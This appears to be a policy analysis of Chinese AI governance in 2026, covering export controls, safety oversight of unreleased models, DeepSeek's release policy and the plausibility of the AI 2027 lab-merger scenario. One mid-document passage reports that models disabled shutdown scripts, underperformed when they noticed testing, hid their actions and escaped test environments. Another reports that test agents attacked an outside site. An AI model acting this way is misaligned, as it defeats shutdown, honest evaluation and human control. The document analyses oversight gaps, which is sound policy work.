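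Public comment closed on 15 November. Two days later Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) defended the draft as routine and repeated the ministry's assurances about open source. There was no sign of a final catalogue by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still treated the draft as a proposal on 3 December, though the firm's lawyers seem to have written the article during the comment period. A long wait would be normal, since MOFCOM took almost a year to finish the revision it proposed in December 2022 and about six months to finish the one it proposed in January 2025. MOFCOM did impose export controls on some legged robots and their software on 30 November, but under a separate system for goods with military uses.

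### Central control, or protection for the companies?

These measures can be read as the first stage of central control. Ryan Etzcorn of Ankura China Advisors, a consultancy, called the draft "more than routine maintenance" in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A government that planned to pool its AI industry would first want to stop researchers and companies from leaving, and Beijing has acted in roughly that order. Licensing also gives officials a power they can use later without passing a new law, since the ministry could stop issuing even automatic licences.

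This would matter most for open models, which the CAC's rules do not clearly cover. If the ministries adopt the October draft, publishing the weights of a restricted model will count as an export and need a licence, which Beijing could refuse. That would give Beijing most of the legal powers it would need for the sudden ban in CFG's Plateau scenario, which has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

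The exemptions suggest a milder aim. Chinese developers earn money abroad mainly by selling access through APIs and apps, which the draft does not restrict, and they win users by publishing weights, which it makes nearly automatic. MOFCOM also says that it consulted the main companies beforehand, and the draft is much milder than the ideas in Reuters' account of the summer meetings. It does not make a leak a national security offence or limit who may fund a start-up, but a catalogue of technologies would be an odd place for such rules, and officials could still issue them separately. Yuyuantantian, a state-linked account, said the aim was to "define boundaries rather than simply restrict the export of AI technology". Such an account would be expected to say that, but DeepSeek and MiniMax did get through registration within a week.

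Beijing's policy favours companies that stay Chinese and sell to the world from China. This can protect a company's business but hurt its owners. Manus's founders and investors, for example, lost a $2 billion sale. Future founders will find it harder to sell to an American buyer, and investors who can't count on such a sale may pay less for a stake.

Most of the controls fit either reading, since a government would keep its researchers at home whether it was planning a merger or just didn't want Meta or OpenAI to hire them. Beijing's treatment of open models is more informative. A government preparing a closed site like the one in AI 2027 would have little reason to let its best laboratories publish their weights, since every release lets American developers study their work. In October 2026 Beijing chose to make such releases easy. That is fairly good evidence that it wasn't then preparing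 a closed national project, although it could reverse that policy quickly and the new licences would help it do so.

The clearest sign of a change would be a refused licence for an open release. Another would be a rule that covered activity within China, because the October draft governs only what leaves the country. It doesn't require Alibaba to show its training code to DeepSeek, and a company that never exports a model has nothing to register.

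## Would Beijing know about a dangerous model before its release?

A company that neither offers its strongest model to the Chinese public nor sends it abroad has nothing to file with the CAC or register with the commerce ministry. In AI 2027, the most dangerous models, such as OpenBrain's Agent-4, are kept in-house this way. Officials outside a real laboratory would have to learn about such a model through other channels. Several exist, and in most of them the company does the testing.

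| Channel | Is it binding? | Who tests | Does it cover unreleased models? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National safety governance framework, third version, September 2026 | No | Mostly the developer | Yes, as advice |
| Ethics review rules, April 2026 | Yes, on a trial basis | A committee the company sets up or hires, with experts for high-risk cases | Yes |
| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | Partly; officials are drafting a mandatory standard | The developer | Unclear |
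| Industry safety commitments, December 2024 | No | The developer | If the company chooses |
| World Internet Conference visits, June 2026 | No | The companies; visitors looked at their procedures | No reported access |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | No known power to demand access | The laboratory | Only if the developer agrees |
| DeepSeek's release policy, December 2026 | Only as DeepSeek's own rule | DeepSeek | Yes, before it publishes weights |

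### What the national framework covers

TC260, the committee behind the CAC's filing standard, also writes a broader document on AI risk, with versions published in 2024, 2025 and on 14 September 2026. It drafted the third under the CAC's guidance with research institutes and companies, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In the 2025 version, TC260 warned that terrorists could use AI to design and make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, as China Daily reported, and recommended "establishing an AI safety assessment system". The Carnegie Endowment thought this recommendation notable but added that the science of measuring AI safety was still immature everywhere, including China.

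The 2026 version comes much closer to the dangers in AI 2027. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes AI that has begun to improve itself at an accelerating rate, and raises the question of whether people will be able to predict and control where it goes. The framework also cites cases from industry reports. Some models altered or disabled their shutdown scripts. Others noticed that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or hid what they had done. A few broke out of an isolated test environment and into real outside systems to get a better score. The framework adds that such behaviour makes safety tests less trustworthy.

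This is a change from what Graylin and colleagues reported from Shanghai in July. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators described "safety" as mostly security and information control, and he found little interest in loss of control among the laboratories. His co-author Paul Triolo was more optimistic and called Xi's remarks on AI safety at the conference groundbreaking. The September text supports Triolo, at least about what officials have read, but it doesn't show that provincial inspectors now ask different questions.

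The framework also doesn't oblige anyone to report anything. The foreign ministry spokesman presented its contents as recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). The framework's method of ranking risks suits products better than research. It calls for officials to grade a system by how intelligent it is, where people use it and how widely they use it. A model still in training has no users or setting, so only its intelligence would count.

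*중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean commentary in OhmyNews, describes how the framework is supposed to gain force. TC260's recommendations become national standards, the standards become detailed rules for each industry, and companies apply those rules. But the national standard for filing left out TC260's earlier sentence on AI that deceives people or copies itself.

### Duties that reach into the laboratory

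The most promising binding rules are about AI agents. In May 2026 the CAC, the planning commission and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a risk. They told developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, according to a Reuters report in Outlook India, *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, urged particular vigilance against frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems.

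Those attacks begin inside a laboratory, so a CAC official has at least located the problem correctly. The standard's drafters must still decide whether it covers an agent that a company runs only for its own engineers. It won't if they follow the Interim Measures, which exempt in-house use.

The draft ethics review rules covered companies, universities and other organisations that create AI models, whether or not they offer them to the public. Each had to set up an ethics committee or hire one to confirm that its technology did not endanger lives or undermine the Party-led social order, according to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. The government issued a final trial version in April 2026. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* describes a system in which institutions review their own work, experts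 also review high-risk cases, and the process is closely tied to algorithm filing and security assessments.

Of the requirements in these rules, expert review comes closest to obliging developers to tell outsiders about an unfinished model. How much outsiders learn depends on what counts as high risk and who decides whether a project qualifies. If the developer's own committee decides, a developer that underestimates its model's risk will never send it for expert review.

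Officials can learn about accidents a little more easily. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to report security incidents, so if a Chinese agent broke into a bank, the bank would have to tell the authorities. But the developer might not know that its agent was responsible. And if an agent sabotaged its owner's safety research without touching anyone else's network, the sabotage might not look like a security incident.

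### Who could test a model independently

China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has advocated, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Beijing relies instead on standards, security assessments, outside testing and developers' own obligations. Chinese state media treated American calls for slower AI development with suspicion, and one newspaper called them a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance.

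The best-equipped outside tester is probably the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-supported institute that trains its own large models. Its OpenCompass system runs hundreds of tests on language and multimodal models. Triolo argues that serious evaluation requires the skills of people who build such models, plus access to training checkpoints and a model's internal workings. The laboratory has the skills, but he found little public evidence that it can legally demand early access to a model from Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically affect a regulator's decision. The laboratory also competes with these companies, which gives them a reason to refuse access.

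Tsinghua University also has a group that develops international evaluation standards, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led by Zeng Yi, studies catastrophic risks and has built a benchmark for them. Both belong to a loose network formed around the China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in early 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American government testing bodies. Any of these groups can download an open-weight model and examine it thoroughly, but only once the weights are public.

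The World Internet Conference, a state-founded international body, sent its AI committee to visit companies in the first half of 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Mobilizes Tech Champions to Standardize State-Managed Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), which is openly hostile to Beijing, calls this a "sweeping inspection", but the details are milder. The committee went to its own member companies, which were Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu and three cybersecurity firms. The visitors reported that these companies managed risk from training through to release, with internal evaluations, content filters and red-team tests, in which staff attack a model to find its weaknesses. They planned to use what they learned in a proposal for international risk standards.

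Nothing in that account suggests that the visitors tested a model or saw an unreleased one. The companies it names do not include DeepSeek, ByteDance, Tencent or Moonshot. The trip looks more like research for a policy paper than like an inspection, and a company could easily have hidden something from the visitors.

Voluntary promises have produced little that outsiders can check. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed an industry alliance's safety commitments, which covered red-teaming. But SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies in October 2026 and found published safety results for only 3.6% of them, about 31, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

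The companies may have tested many more. A person familiar with the matter told the South China Morning Post that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for "frontier risks" by September 2025 without telling the public (*DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks'*, 2025). Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, attribute this secrecy to Beijing's caution about AI risk. If they are right, we can infer very little from the lack of published results about what companies tell officials in private.

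### DeepSeek's three levels

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek posted a summary of its policy on four risks it calls systemic: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The company describes the policy as an internal framework for a model's whole life cycle, according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026).

DeepSeek evaluates what a model can do, what it tends to do, and whether the safeguards work, as 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) explains. The company considers a model that could deceive people but shows no inclination to do so a different case from one that does. It also assesses the publication of weights separately from its website and API. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters on DeepSeek's servers, so the company tests models it plans to publish with those filters switched off. In each of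 the four areas, it then compares the model with the best ones already available:

| Level | Ability in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the world frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards and committee approval; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
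| L3 | At or above the world frontier | As for L2, plus an internal record showing a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, publish a different version or remove the dangerous ability.

A model's level depends partly on what other companies have released, so it can change. Suppose DeepSeek trains a model that writes better malware than any model people can download, but is weaker than Anthropic's Mythos. It is L2 for cyberattacks, and the committee has to approve its release. If Moonshot then publishes a stronger model, the DeepSeek model drops to L1 without having become any safer. This is reasonable in that another model adds little danger if its abilities are already freely available. But if every laboratory reasoned this way, the least cautious one would set the standard for the rest.

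Deciding whether a model has reached L3 may also be hard. DeepSeek presumably can't run its own tests on a restricted model such as Mythos Preview, so it would have to compare its results with published scores. DeepSeek says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an international discussion that is still emerging.

A new ethics committee at DeepSeek must approve the publication of any L2 or L3 weights, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. Its members, at least seven, come from DeepSeek's management and its security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts when necessary. Press accounts of the policy mention no government seat on the committee and no duty to tell a regulator what it decides. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) refers to "traceable internal written records"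 for L3 models.

Officials could still use those records. Before the policy, an inspector who asked DeepSeek how dangerous a model was might have received an improvised answer. Now there should be a document, which officials can demand under either the Interim Measures or the intelligence law. The committee may also be partly a response to the state. DeepSeek calls it an AI technology ethics committee, the kind of body the April rules require. Officials could ask about its work when they review a filing.

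The conditions in the press accounts concern release. The accounts mention no point during training when the committee must step in, and no approval for using a model inside the company. If DeepSeek built an L3 model and kept it for its own researchers, the committee might never have to vote on it. 刘 also doubts that a company will keep its promises once safety conflicts with its commercial interests. That conflict is likely to arise with DeepSeek's best models, because its reputation and many of its users depend on its publishing weights.

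Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities, Actualno reports. A company can't deliberately reduce an ability without measuring it in some way, so both must have known something about what their models could do before release. Nobody has reported whether they shared those measurements with the CAC. The reduction may not last in open-weight models, because users can weaken or remove the protections and the developer can't repair every copy, as TC260's drafters point out.

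### What the incident channel assumes

After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue between the two governments, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Beijing calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

Graylin had heard a detailed proposal of this kind in Shanghai two months earlier. Its supporters wanted both countries to use the same incident categories, reporting form and urgency thresholds, without needing common laws. Their precedent was the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the American and Soviet navies agreed on how to behave when their ships met.

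The comparison has a weak point, because a navy commands its own ships and captains report collisions to it. For Beijing to warn Washington about a runaway model, the company would have to notice the problem, recognise it as serious and tell officials promptly. An American case from the summer shows how the first step can fail. Agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Until then, it could not have told the American government whose agents they were.

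The channel might improve Beijing's knowledge over time. An official who has to answer American questions about a Chinese model has a reason to question the laboratory first, and may want a permanent arrangement for doing so. Until then, Washington will struggle to interpret Chinese silence, which could mean that nothing has happened, that Beijing is hiding something or that nobody has told Beijing. The same ambiguity would arise under a treaty like Plan A, with higher stakes.

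### Do officials know more than the rules show?

Published rules may be a poor guide to what Beijing knows, because officials can also learn about a laboratory from Party members on its staff, state-appointed directors, the security services and researchers who brief them after trips abroad. On this view, it hardly matters that DeepSeek's committee has no government member, since someone at the company will inform the government anyway.

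The best evidence that Beijing would know is that the commerce ministry's talks with developers in the summer of 2026 reportedly covered unreleased models. Officials therefore knew that such models existed and could summon the people who built them. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models such as Mythos could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure, according to Outlook India. That concern gives his ministry an obvious reason to ask what Chinese models can do.

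There is also some evidence that Beijing might not know. When an Alibaba engineer found the Log4j flaw in 2021, officials were not told promptly, even though the company had Party members on its staff and Alibaba Cloud was a partner of the industry ministry. The ministry punished Alibaba Cloud, which may have made companies quicker to report since then. But a software flaw is much easier to recognise and describe than a model that behaves well only while someone is testing it.

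Visitors with good access can't settle the question either. Laboratory leaders told Graylin in July that the government was not pressing them to stop publishing weights, although newspapers were reporting that officials had discussed limits with major companies. He suggests that the laboratories may not have heard yet, that officials may have disagreed, or that the planned limits may have been narrow. The leaders may also have known and preferred not to tell a foreigner. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, and reports by Party members and security officers would be even harder to trace.

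Through informal contacts, officials would probably hear about a large training run, but they would be much less likely to hear about a model's hidden abilities, which the plot of AI 2027 depends on. An official with one talkative acquaintance at Alibaba could learn that a run was under way, roughly how many chips it used and when it should finish. To learn that the model could help someone break into a power grid, the official would need test results and a person who understood them. Perhaps nobody at the company would know whether the model was hiding abilities from them.

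Training abroad makes this harder, because Chinese inspectors can't easily visit the rented data centres where many of the most advanced models are trained. Since the US licensing rule of November 2026, American officials may have more paperwork on some of those training runs than the CAC does.

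## Could Beijing merge the laboratories quickly if its leaders chose to?

Officials could order laboratories to merge without understanding their models. China's leaders are not known to have given AI companies such an order, so people debating how it would go have to reason from other things the Chinese state has done in a hurry. People who expect a quick merger usually start with nuclear weapons and zero-Covid, while sceptics start with computer chips.

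### The bomb and the satellite

Party leaders decided to build nuclear weapons in January 1955. China tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, and it launched a satellite in April 1970. Chinese officials call the effort "two bombs, one satellite". Work continued through a famine and the departure of Soviet advisers in 1960. In November 1962 Premier Zhou Enlai took charge of a special commission that could give orders to ministries and provinces, and the first test followed in less than two years. Hundreds of factories and institutes contributed, and physicists moved from Beijing and other cities to a secret base on the Qinghai plateau, much as the researchers in AI 2027 eventually move to Tianwan.

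The hydrogen bomb is the most relevant part of this case because developing it involved merging research teams. In January 1965, about thirty physicists working on the theory at a separate institute transferred to the main weapons laboratory. By the end of that year, one of them, Yu Min, had led a group to a workable design. China exploded its hydrogen bomb 32 months after its atomic bomb, while the United States took more than seven years.

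But everyone involved already worked for the state, and the two teams reported to the same ministry. The weapons programme had no founders or shareholders to satisfy, and physicists posted to the Qinghai plateau could not leave for better-paid jobs at a competitor. The programme also took longer than people tend to remember, with nearly ten years between the decision and the first test, and almost two between Zhou's commission and the test. *AI 2027* allows about one year to merge private companies that compete with one another.

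### Zero-Covid

On 23 January 2020 officials announced at about two in the morning that Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, would be locked down at ten. Builders put up a 1,000-bed hospital in ten days. Over about six weeks, the rest of the country sent some 42,000 medical workers to Wuhan and its province. The Wuhan response is the best recent example of how fast the Party can move, and it required private companies and ordinary citizens to obey as well as state employees.

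Most of this was the state using its power to stop things on an enormous scale. An official can easily see whether a shop is shut or a street is empty, but it's much harder to see whether a researcher is trying. The medical teams are a closer match for a laboratory merger, since doctors are skilled and they moved quickly. But they mostly came from public hospitals, did work they already knew how to do and went home after a couple of months.

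The state did not merge the companies that supplied software and new science for the zero-Covid campaign. Alibaba's affiliate Ant and Tencent each built "health codes", the phone passes that determined who could travel, and provinces often refused to accept one another's codes. For vaccines, officials backed five technical approaches at several companies, some state-owned and some private. Sinopharm, a state company, won approval for a vaccine of a traditional type in December 2020. Regulators did not authorise a Chinese mRNA vaccine, the newer type that Pfizer and Moderna were already selling abroad, until March 2023, after zero-Covid had ended following nearly three years in force.

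The vaccine programme is a better comparison for AI than the lockdowns are. It produced a familiar type of vaccine quickly but took longer to produce an unfamiliar one. Although leaders badly wanted results, they chose to keep several teams competing.

### The whole-of-nation system

Chinese officials attribute such successes to the "whole-of-nation system", which concentrates state, military, academic and company resources on one technical goal. The bomb programme is its founding example, and China later used the same approach to win Olympic medals. In September 2022 a Party commission chaired by Xi endorsed a "new" version for critical technologies. It leaves room for markets and private companies, which the original did not need to.

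Xi has applied the doctrine to AI. In April 2025 he told the Politburo that China should use the system's advantages in AI and focus on applications. In February 2026, at a technology park outside Beijing, he urged officials and entrepreneurs to make full use of the country's ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings. The Greek news site Enikos carried New York Times reporting on the visit in *Σι Τζινπίνγκ* (2026).

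The doctrine arguably gives officials permission to attempt a merger and makes refusal look unpatriotic. But in practice, the state was spreading its resources over many firms with different products. The park where Xi was speaking houses hundreds of companies, and the city offers them free computing power worth tens of millions of dollars.

China's Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030 is also evidence against an approaching merger. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan, Ben Murphy of CSET points out that it gives "leading enterprises" more freedom to choose their technical approach, their partners and how they spend the money on state-funded projects. Murphy thinks Beijing worries that too much Chinese research happens in state institutes, away from companies that could sell it. A national laboratory for AI would make that problem worse.

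Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* criticises American observers for treating Chinese ambitions as achievements and single examples as the whole picture. The whole-of-nation argument is open to the same criticism, because its supporters tend to list the projects that worked.

### Merging companies the state owns

Beijing has merged large state-owned companies within a year. In December 2014 its two train makers, CNR and CSR, which had been undercutting each other for contracts abroad, announced that they would combine. Their successor, CRRC, began trading in June 2015. They were a fairly easy case, though, because they had the same owner, made similar trains and had been parts of a single company until 2000.

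By contrast, a friendly merger in AI computing failed. In May 2025 the chip designer Hygon announced a plan to absorb Sugon, a server maker with roots in the Chinese Academy of Sciences that already owned more than a quarter of Hygon. The companies abandoned the plan in December, citing its size, the number of parties involved and changes in the market. Beijing had not ordered the merger, so its failure doesn't show that an ordered one would fail, but it does show how much companies have to settle even when both want to combine and already have a large owner in common. Tencent and Alibaba would have far more to settle, and neither has asked to merge.

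### The semiconductor funds

Sceptics prefer the example of chips, because the technology is recent and Beijing has wanted it badly for a long time. The government set up a national semiconductor fund in September 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, then added a second of about 204 billion in 2019 and a third of 344 billion in 2024. In July 2022 anti-corruption investigators opened cases against the fund's head, Ding Wenwu, and several people at the company that managed its money. They also investigated Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip conglomerate that the fund had backed and that defaulted on its debts in 2020. A court gave Zhao a suspended death sentence in 2025.

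The money also attracted people who knew nothing about chips. In 2017 a company called Hongxin announced a 128 billion yuan factory in Wuhan and hired a famous engineer from TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, to run it. The local government took over the half-built site in 2020, and the factory never went into production.

The funds also produced real companies. SMIC makes Huawei's AI chips, and Yangtze Memory, founded in 2016, sells advanced storage chips. After twelve years of slow but persistent effort, China has a working chip industry that is still behind the world's best, along with a good deal of waste and some criminal cases.

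The chip funds are only partly comparable to AI. They mostly paid for separate factories in competing cities, so their failures are better evidence of how the state spreads money than of how it would run one laboratory. Officials would also find fraud easier to catch in AI, because anyone can test a finished language model in an afternoon, whereas it takes years to find out whether a chip factory works. But a merger would put a few officials in control of billions of dollars of chips and salaries, which could lead to the kind of fraud seen in the chip funds.

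### Open-ended research and people who can leave

The more general objection is that most of the successes were technologies that already existed elsewhere. Chinese engineers in 1962 knew that a bomb would work because other countries had exploded one, and high-speed trains were running in Japan and France before China built its network. In both cases, engineers could plan backwards from a known result. Researchers trying to build a better AI than any that exists don't know which experiments will succeed, so managers can't schedule their discoveries.

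This is a good objection to a national project that tries to lead the world, but a weaker one to a project that tries to catch up, because Chinese laboratories usually follow American ones by some months and know roughly what is possible. In AI 2027 the merged project works mainly from a stolen American model, so much of its research is copying. The hydrogen bomb also counts against the objection, because Yu Min knew that such a weapon existed but had to work out for himself how to build it.

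The objection about people is harder to answer. The best AI researchers have changed employers often, and DeepSeek has lost some of its own to rivals. Many hold shares or options that a forced merger might make worthless. In *Shooting the Suns*, published in The Ideas Letter, Nicholas Bequelin of Yale Law School describes a sharp divide in Chinese working life. People "within the system" have careers tied to performance targets that pass the leadership's goals down the ranks, while business people outside it have much more freedom but depend on officials for licences and credit. A merger would move several hundred researchers from the freer side into the system at once.

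Beijing could probably keep the researchers from leaving after a merger, because the travel limits of 2025 and 2026 make it hard to leave the country and there would be no leading rival at home to join. It is less clear that they would have good ideas in the merged laboratory. State laboratories in China and elsewhere have done excellent work, so a merger might well succeed in the end. But AI 2027 assumes a smooth first year, when the researchers would be moving, quarrelling over whose code to keep and adjusting to new managers.

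### Four eras of AI policy

How likely the leaders are to try a merger depends partly on how confident they feel about Chinese technology and how well the economy is growing. Singer and Sheehan argued in July 2025 that these two factors have driven Chinese AI policy through four eras.

| Era | Confidence in Chinese AI | Growth | Policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go-Go, 2017 to early 2020 | Behind, but catching up | Steady, about 6.5% a year | National plan, heavy investment, little regulation |
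| Crackdown, 2020 to late 2022 | High, especially in facial recognition | 8.4% in 2021 | Algorithm rules, fines and investigations |
| Catch-Up, late 2022 to early 2025 | Shaken by ChatGPT and American chip controls | About 3% in 2022 | Softer rules, and a larger role for the economic planners |
| Crossroads, from early 2025 | Restored by DeepSeek | Weak | Unsettled |

In Singer and Sheehan's account, leaders who feel behind use technology to promote growth and tolerate more freedom, while leaders who feel strong tighten control. In the Crossroads era, confidence and the economy push policy in different directions. Singer and Sheehan expected renewed confidence to bring new controls, and said an improving economy would make Beijing more willing to impose them. They did not say how far Beijing would go.

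They write that confidence and growth moved together until 2025, but their table of eras includes an exception. In the Go-Go era, growth was strong while China felt behind, and policy was loose. If that era is a fair guide, confidence affects policy more than growth does, and 2026 should have brought tighter control despite the weak economy, though one era is thin evidence.

Control did tighten during the year, mostly through the travel limits, the Manus order and the draft export licences, though the economy had not clearly recovered first. In DigiChina's forum in March, Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins still described an urban middle class demoralised by the property bust. So far this fits an account in which confidence is the main factor.

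It is less clear that confidence moved officials. The Straits Times reported that Chinese start-ups had made significant progress over the summer in closing the gap with American companies, which would explain some boldness. But it also reported in July that officials were worried about Mythos, which suggests they felt vulnerable. On Singer and Sheehan's account, leaders who feel vulnerable would loosen control, and in some ways they did. They moved towards letting companies buy Nvidia chips again and made it easy to publish model weights. Beijing tightened control over what left the country while leaving companies fairly free inside it, so a single scale from loose to tight can't describe its policy.

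None of the four eras includes a merger of leading AI companies. During the Crackdown, when the state was most willing to hurt the industry, it punished companies one at a time and left them separate. A merger would also require officials to tighten control and push for faster progress at the same time, and in Singer and Sheehan's history they have usually alternated between the two.

### General AI or wide adoption?

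A leader would have little reason to merge the laboratories unless he thought very powerful AI was near and getting there first mattered most. Most of what Chinese leaders publish about AI is about getting factories, hospitals and schools to use it. The Five-Year Plan mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the previous plan, but according to the writer Johanna Costigan it only encourages the "exploration" of routes to general-purpose AI. The government's work report for 2026 does not mention general-purpose AI. Costigan concludes that Beijing regards the goal as worth some research but not as urgent.

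The latest evidence supports this. At an event on AI adoption held from 1 to 3 December, the industry ministry counted more than 6,600 AI companies and said over 30% of large industrial firms were using AI, according to the Bulgarian newspaper article *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай надхвърли 1,2 трилиона* (24 часа). The ministry also promised work on advanced chips, basic algorithms and "world models", which learn to predict how their surroundings behave. Some researchers see world models as a route to general AI, so the ministry is paying attention to frontier research as well as adoption.

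Bequelin also argues from the Chinese word for "general" in "artificial general intelligence", *tongyong*, which suggests something in wide use more than something that thinks like a person. The argument is weak, because DeepSeek's founder uses the same term for an ambition very like OpenAI's.

There are better reasons to doubt that Beijing cares only about adoption. The plan explores building "ultra-large" computing clusters, a national fund bought voting rights in DeepSeek, and officials now read and write about AI that improves itself. Leaders may also say less about general AI in public than in private, since announcing a race would invite tighter American controls. Their aims could change quickly. Bequelin describes how the American victory over Iraq in 1991, the capture of an American spy plane in 2001 and Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 each convinced Chinese leaders that they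 were dangerously exposed. A cyberattack using a model like Mythos could convince them that they are dangerously exposed in AI.

His examples also show that resolve does not bring quick results. These shocks accelerated projects including BeiDou, the satellite navigation system China had begun in 1994, but China did not complete BeiDou's global network until 2020.

### What Chinese readers were told about AI 2027

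*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, from April 2025, looked for signs of Beijing's thinking in nine Chinese items about the scenario, including news articles, videos, blog posts and a forum thread, mostly from the four days after the scenario's release. Many of them left China out. One article, which ran on Sina Finance and the news site The Paper, printed a timeline that omitted everything involving China, including DeepCent and the theft of the American model. A video account uploaded part of a long interview with two of the scenario's contributors and stopped before the section on the race with China.

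The study proposes that censorship could show how seriously the government takes general AI. If leaders came to see general AI as a national security priority, censors might block foreign forecasts more consistently, restrict domestic discussion more tightly and promote an official line on China's ambitions. They were doing little of this in April 2025, when readers in China could open the AI 2027 website without special software, even though its scenario includes a coup against the Party.

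The researchers could not tell whether a cautious writer, an editor or an official had removed the Chinese parts, and they caution against drawing conclusions from the Sina article alone. Most of the items also had tiny audiences, and censors tend to concentrate on material that could mobilise large numbers of people. The only full Chinese translation the researchers found had 105 views. The forum thread was an exception, with about 155,000 views, and many of its commenters complained that the scenario was biased against China.

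The website could be freely available because Beijing does not care about general AI, or because censors have not noticed a long English document. The method would be more useful if someone repeated it every few months, because a sudden change would be easier to interpret than a single week in which the site stayed available. Even then, it would measure what leaders want, not whether they could carry out a merger.

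### Scoring AI 2027's prediction for mid-2026

*AI 2027* made a checkable prediction about China. The merger of the laboratories would start in mid-2026 and take about a year, so only its early stages should have happened by December 2026.

| Item | What AI 2027 has by the end of 2026 | What had happened by December 2026 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leader's commitment | The General Secretary commits fully to a race for general AI | Xi made AI a high priority, with most emphasis on using it | Partly |
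| Information sharing | A state mechanism; companies share ideas, then model weights | Companies published weights and papers for everyone; no known state mechanism | Not as described |
| Merger | Companies split tasks between their data centres under DeepCent's lead | Leading companies still competing; more developers entering | No sign |
| Single site | The guarded Centralized Development Zone (CDZ) at Tianwan, taking delivery of most new chips | Several large clusters planned; no known national site | No sign |
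| Chip share | Almost half of national compute in the collective, and over 90% of new chips going to the CDZ | The largest companies ordering chips for themselves | No sign |

Some scores are more reliable than others, because some of these things would be easier to hide. A few senior researchers from Alibaba and DeepSeek could meet every month without any outsider hearing of it. The loss of 90% of new chips would be hard to hide, because ByteDance, Tencent and their suppliers would notice at once, and foreign reporters cover Chinese chip orders closely. A site that draws a gigawatt or more would also be visible from space. The lack of any sign of a mechanism for sharing ideas is therefore weak evidence that none exists, while the lack of any sign of a national site is fairly strong evidence.

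AI 2027 was arguably too cautious about information sharing in one respect. Chinese laboratories already share more than ideas, because they publish their models' weights. *Chinese tech firms deepen open source push amid AI pacing debate* (Jing, 2026) describes them continuing to do this in September while American executives talked about slowing down. But publication also helps American developers, which the scenario's General Secretary would not want.

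More companies had been entering the industry. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reported in October that three well-known companies from other parts of the technology industry had started building their own large models. It compared them to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash, which seems to mean the game studio miHoYo, the phone maker Xiaomi and the delivery company Meituan. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that Manus went back to raising money from investors. After cancelling Manus's sale, officials could have used it to start merging laboratories, but they let it continue independently.

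### Pooling of data and computing power

Beijing centralised some of its data work on 20 October 2026 by launching China National Data Group, a state-owned company that will gather national data, move it between regions and industries, and sell its use. The News International's *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital economy* reports that the agency that holds the big state enterprises supervises the group and that state telecoms and power companies back it. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang called it a strategic decision by the top leadership, according to *Китай создал государственную компанию для развития ИИ* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT. The company had not yet explained which projects it would run or how others could get the data. China's data agency has also helped 106 industry consortia build data sets for AI.

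The state arranged these alliances, and good data would help every laboratory. But most of what they pool already belongs to public bodies or to their members, and they do not extend to the laboratories' own training data, code or staff.

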